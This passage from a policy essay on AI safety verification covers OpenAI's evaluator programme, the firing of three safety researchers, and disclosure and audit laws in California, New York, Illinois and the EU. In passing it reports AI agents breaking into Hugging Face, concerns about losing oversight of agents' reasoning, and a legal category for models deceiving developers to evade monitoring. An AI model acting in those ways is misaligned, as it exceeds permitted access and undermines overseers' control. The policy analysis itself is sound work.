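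Evaluators still see far less than an employee can. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it but isn't on the approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

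In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the programme but objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is probably the most important gap in the programme. Apollo's project resembles AAL-2 in its length and access to training records, but an AAL-2 audit would also examine how the company makes decisions.

By early December the programme had produced detailed terms but little evidence about safety. Transluce's six weeks would run until at least late December, and Apollo's four months until March 2027.

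### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, so a dispute at OpenAI worried many evaluators. On October 8, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had worked on safety there, said publicly that the company had fired them the week before.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says a manager told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any intellectual property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the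 company's commitment to safety* (2026), another NPR story, reports that Wang says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed the access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI disputes their account. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that an investigation found the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It told NPR that all three had broken the rules more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

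Both accounts are attested claims. OpenAI hasn't published the findings of its investigation, and Korbak says he received no written reasons. The accounts may describe some of the same actions, which Korbak regarded as his job and OpenAI could regard as mishandling. An outsider can't settle this without the investigation file, which OpenAI could show to an independent reviewer without making it public.

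Whoever is right, the dismissals could affect future evaluations, because an employee who isn't sure why Korbak was fired may tell Apollo less. Balesni says former colleagues are afraid to speak, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI says many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations.

### What happens after an evaluator finds a problem?

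An audit does little good if the company ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 449 evaluation reports that governments, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of 1,120 findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for a significant risk. The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of those, or 86 percent.

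Companies may have ignored far fewer than 86 percent of the findings, because a response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a new safeguard, that the company had publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding. A company that quietly fixed its filter the next day would count as not having responded. An outsider has no way to work out the true share of ignored findings.

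Governments did little to make up for this. The researchers looked for policy effects from 211 adverse findings, a broader group that included less serious risks. They found effects from 40 of the findings, and only one case involved binding action. They suggest that AI needs formal procedures for responding to findings and checking fixes, like those in the food, drug and transport industries.

Companies could improve on the 86 percent figure without waiting for such procedures. When OpenAI patches a flaw that METR found, it could publish a dated note that credits the finding and describes the fix in general terms. It could then let METR retry the attack and publish whether it still works.

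## What do laws and public commitments require companies to show?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make the largest AI developers publish safety information and forbid them to mislead people about catastrophic risk. The European Union has its own rules. All of these laws require companies to publish summaries, but none requires them to publish test prompts, transcripts or scoring rules. Most of the claims companies publish under these laws are therefore attested.

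California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. It puts the main duties on "large frontier developers", defined as companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in the AGORA database of AI legislation). New York's RAISE Act, as rewritten in a bill from the New York State Senate (2026), and Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, use the same definitions and much of the same wording. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states have set a de facto national standard, because developers offer their models nationwide.

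Most of the safety information that the EU's AI Act requires goes to regulators. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data and keep technical documentation for the authorities. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice, which companies may sign to help show that they comply, also requires a safety framework and a report on each model, both of which go to the EU's AI Office.

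| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | What the company publishes | What only an authority or auditor sees | If a statement is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | A safety framework, and summaries of each new model's risk assessments and their results | Summaries of risks from the company's internal use of its models; incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
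| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties start a year later | The same, plus a redacted audit report | The same, and the auditor also sees unredacted documents | The same as in New York |
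| EU AI Act | Applies to new general-purpose models since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | A summary of the training data | Technical documentation; incident reports for the most powerful models | For misleading information given to regulators, up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks | The fuller framework and model reports | No fines of its own, but the AI Act still applies |

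### What California's law covers

A large developer in California must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to recognise dangerous capabilities, its protection of model weights and its use of outside evaluators. The company chooses the thresholds, and it could apparently meet the requirement on evaluators by describing a policy of rarely using them.

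Because a company can be penalized for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to promise little. A promise like "We will consider appropriate safeguards" is almost impossible to break, while "We will block at least 95 percent of 2,000 test requests before release" is easy to break. The Attorney General could argue, though, that a framework as vague as the first promise doesn't meet the law's requirements. New York asks companies to describe "in detail" how they handle the same subjects, and lets a new state office consider further publication requirements. That office could make the frameworks much more specific.

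SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. The ban extends beyond official reports, so it could cover an interview or a blog post. But "catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The invented malware filter stops people from getting a chatbot's help with their own attacks, and that kind of help doesn't seem to fit any of these categories. So a company could probably exaggerate the 97 percent figure without breaking this part of SB 53.

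The ban exempts a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive might sincerely say that a bioweapons filter covers all of a company's traffic when nobody has checked the contractors' accounts. The executive's sincerity would help show good faith, but the company would still have to argue that making the claim without checking was reasonable.

All three states forbid any developer of a frontier model from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but their main civil penalties apply only to large developers. A startup with $400 million in revenue could break the rule without facing those penalties.

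California legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the good-faith exception, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York also cut its maximum penalties by 90 percent, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

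### Who can see the redacted text?

In all three states, a company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

This is better than an unexplained redaction, but the company doesn't need approval to redact, and it doesn't have to say whether the missing material affects its conclusion or whether anyone outside the company has read it. Keeping the unredacted original could still discourage abuse, because a court might later compare it with the published version.

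Some information goes only to government authorities. Under SB 53, companies send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours for ordinary reports. These documents are exempt from public-records requests.

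### What will the Illinois auditors check?

Illinois will be the first state to require audits. From January 1, 2028, large developers there must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must be technically competent, its pay may not depend on the result, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. California and New York don't require companies to have their compliance programs independently audited, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

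That last condition may not cover every conflict of interest. The law clearly rules out an auditor who owns shares in the developer, but it doesn't specify whether a consulting firm has a "financial interest" if it earns far more from other business with the developer than from the audit. Critics raised this problem about Accenture and Anthropic.

The auditor gets the unredacted versions of the company's published documents and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The company can require the auditor to read this material on company premises, without copying anything or taking notes. The auditor then writes a report on whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law. The report also includes a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls and describes the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest.

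A company can comply with its own safety framework and still have an unsafe system. If the framework promises to test a filter with 2,000 requests every quarter, the auditor can confirm that the tests took place and that the published summary matches the results. The company's claim of compliance would then be privately verified, even if the tests were poor.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. State officials also get the redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report, but the law still allows redactions, so the auditor may be the only outsider who has seen the full report. The auditor's working notes would be exempt from public-records requests even if the state obtained them.

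Illinois also requires machine-readable summaries of risk assessments "to facilitate verification of model claims". A researcher could write a program to collect every company's reported refusal rate and look for changes between versions. This would help catch contradictions, but a number in a machine-readable file is no easier to check against the original transcripts than the same number in a PDF.

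Companies promised something similar voluntarily in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed on September 29, 2026. The Associated Press and others reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Because the Accord is voluntary, a court couldn't enforce it against a signatory that hired no auditor, whereas in Illinois failing to have the audit would violate the law.

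The state laws could indirectly give such promises some force. If a large developer claimed that an auditor had approved its protection against bioweapons when no audit had happened, the claim could be a false statement about how the developer manages catastrophic risk. California could then penalise the developer for the statement, although it couldn't enforce the Accord.

### The first year of SB 53

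California based its approach on the principle of "trust but verify", proposed in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026), a report for the think tank Carnegie Endowment, explains that AI changes so quickly that acting early could lock in bad rules, while waiting could expose people to serious harm. Under SB 53, the state therefore trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies verify their claims.

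The law is much stronger on the first half of this principle. SB 53 gives the state summaries and incident reports, but it doesn't create a regulator with the power to inspect a company, test its models or demand the data behind a summary. The Attorney General could seek such evidence in a lawsuit, but would first need some reason to suspect a violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law "lacks verification". Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) rated the law "partial" on transparency but gave it a lower rating, "vague", on accountability, partly because it doesn't require independent audits.

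Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step and credit it with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws. But a year after the law passed, they still see some basic questions as open, including which companies it should cover and how detailed the frameworks should be. They say California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

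SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident shows why the second problem is hard. A company must report the theft of a model's weights, or its own loss of control of a model, only if someone dies or is injured as a result. A third category covers harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth doesn't require any harm, but the model must have deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was alarming whether or not anyone was hurt, but whether SB 53 requires a company to report such a break-in could depend on whether it fits the fourth category.

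California's first official report on incidents is due on January 1, 2027, and will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. Readers might learn that several incidents happened but not which companies had them, so they couldn't use the report to check any one company's claims.

Three people who worked on the Carnegie report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' reports. Another has joined Anthropic, and the third, an adviser, has joined OpenAI. The report discloses these moves and says all three did their work on it before changing jobs.

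Employees can sometimes reveal what official reports leave out. California and Illinois protect staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they have reasonable cause to report a serious danger or a violation of the law. They may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and in Illinois also to the state's emergency management agency. Neither state lists outside evaluators such as METR, so these provisions might not protect an employee who tells an evaluator where to look. New York's rewritten act has no equivalent section.

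### Specification, enforcement and impact

Mandatory disclosure is supposed to produce usable evidence. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* identifies three ways it can fail. A "specification gap" exists when the required information can't achieve the law's purpose. An "enforcement gap" exists when nobody makes sure that companies disclose the information accurately. The "impact gap" mentioned earlier exists when disclosure doesn't change developers' conduct or improve the public's understanding.

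The paper is about training data, where the specification gap is easy to see. California's AB 2013 requires developers to describe their datasets, including whether they contain personal information. Even an accurate description would be of little use to a person who wants to know whether a model was trained on their own medical records. They would need something else, such as a way to search the dataset.

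SB 53 has a similar problem. Its stated aim is to give the government and the public "timely and accurate information", but the company has to publish only a summary of each risk assessment. A summary such as "We tested the model's ability to help with biological weapons and found that it was below our threshold" might be enough to comply. An outsider would need most of the record described earlier to check that claim.

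The law helps deter selective publication. A company must summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments it conducts under its framework, along with their results. If it ran five such assessments and reported only the one that went well, it would take a legal risk that a voluntary publisher doesn't face. But the requirement doesn't cover tests outside the framework, which the company writes itself.

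Such an omission is hard to find. The transparency paper distinguishes checking that a company used the data it disclosed from checking that it disclosed all the data it used. The second is very hard for outsiders who don't know what to look for, especially since a model can learn from a document without ever repeating it. Similarly, an outsider with enough detail might rerun a published safety test, but can't rerun one they don't know exists. An Illinois auditor who reads internal records is much more likely to find an undisclosed test, so audits should narrow the enforcement gap for the tests a framework requires.

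The impact gap will probably be the hardest to close. None of the three state laws makes a company withhold a model because its published results are bad, unless the company's own framework requires it. Disclosure could still change behaviour if customers, journalists or legislators respond to it. The transparency paper cites research on 18 disclosure policies, which found that public disclosure was often ineffective, partly because the information was poor and companies found loopholes. It also cites critics who argue that too many disclosures can overwhelm the people they are meant to help.

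This evidence suggests that mandatory disclosure may not produce useful evidence by itself. SB 53 can still be useful, because without a required summary, an investigator might have no specific statement to compare with a company's records.

### Evidence a company must have but need not publish

Under US advertising law, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, according to a 1984 policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). If the company advertises that "tests prove" something, it must have those tests. Otherwise, the evidence it needs depends on factors such as the type of product, the cost of finding evidence, what experts in the field would consider reasonable and the harm a false claim could do.

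The company doesn't have to publish any of this evidence, so the claim can remain attested. But a company without evidence can break the rule even if its claim turns out to be true. If a company advertised, without any testing, that its malware filter blocked 97 percent of requests, a later test confirming that figure wouldn't give it a reasonable basis for the original advertisement. SB 53 covers false or misleading statements, so it might not apply to an untested claim that turns out to be true.

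The FTC has applied this approach to claims about AI products. In 2024 it took action against Evolv, which sold AI-assisted weapons scanners to schools, for overstating what the scanners could detect. The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims about the scanners. In 2025 the agency acted against Workado, which had advertised an AI-text detector as 98 percent accurate. The FTC alleged that the detector was only 53 percent accurate on general text.

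Both products had a narrow purpose and a measurable result. A published refusal rate would fit this pattern fairly well. The claim "Our model poses little risk to society" would be harder to regulate, because a company could argue that it is an opinion or that such claims don't influence customers' purchases. A system card also looks less like an advertisement than a slogan on a sales page does, although customers may rely on both.

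### What a penalty does for an attestation

A penalty for lying can make a company's claims more credible even if the reader never sees the evidence. In the earlier worked example, a company's announcement that its safeguard worked raised a reader's confidence only from 70 to 79 percent, because there was a 0.60 probability that the company would make the announcement even if it was false. If the threat of a penalty cut that probability to 0.30, the same announcement would raise the reader's confidence to 88 percent.

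Penalties can also make honest companies say less. In a forum comment on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, one commenter objected that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. If cautious lawyers cut the chance of an announcement from 0.95 to 0.70 when the safeguard works, an announcement would raise a reader's confidence only to about 84 percent. Silence would become more common and harder to interpret. A reader who heard nothing should then be 50 percent confident that the safeguard worked, compared with 23 percent under the original numbers. Requiring companies to publish summaries limits this problem, since a large developer can't stay completely silent about a new model.

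How much a penalty deters lying depends on its size and the chance of getting caught. One million dollars is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. If a company had a 10 percent chance of paying it, the expected cost of a false statement would be $100,000, which is trivial compared with the value of releasing a major model on time. The EU's limit of 3 percent of revenue is much more serious, at €600 million for a company with €20 billion in revenue. A US case could still damage a company's reputation, and internal records that emerged in court might embarrass it more than the fine.

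Outsiders have little control over whether states enforce their AI safety laws. In California, only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties, and New York and Illinois don't let private citizens sue under their acts. A researcher who believes a company's safety statement is false can publish the reasons or complain to the state, but can't use these laws to force the company to open its files.

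The state laws might not last in their present form. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has actively opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI, and SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. Where federal law doesn't override its own, Illinois lets a company follow federal rules instead of the state's only if the federal rules also require independent audits.
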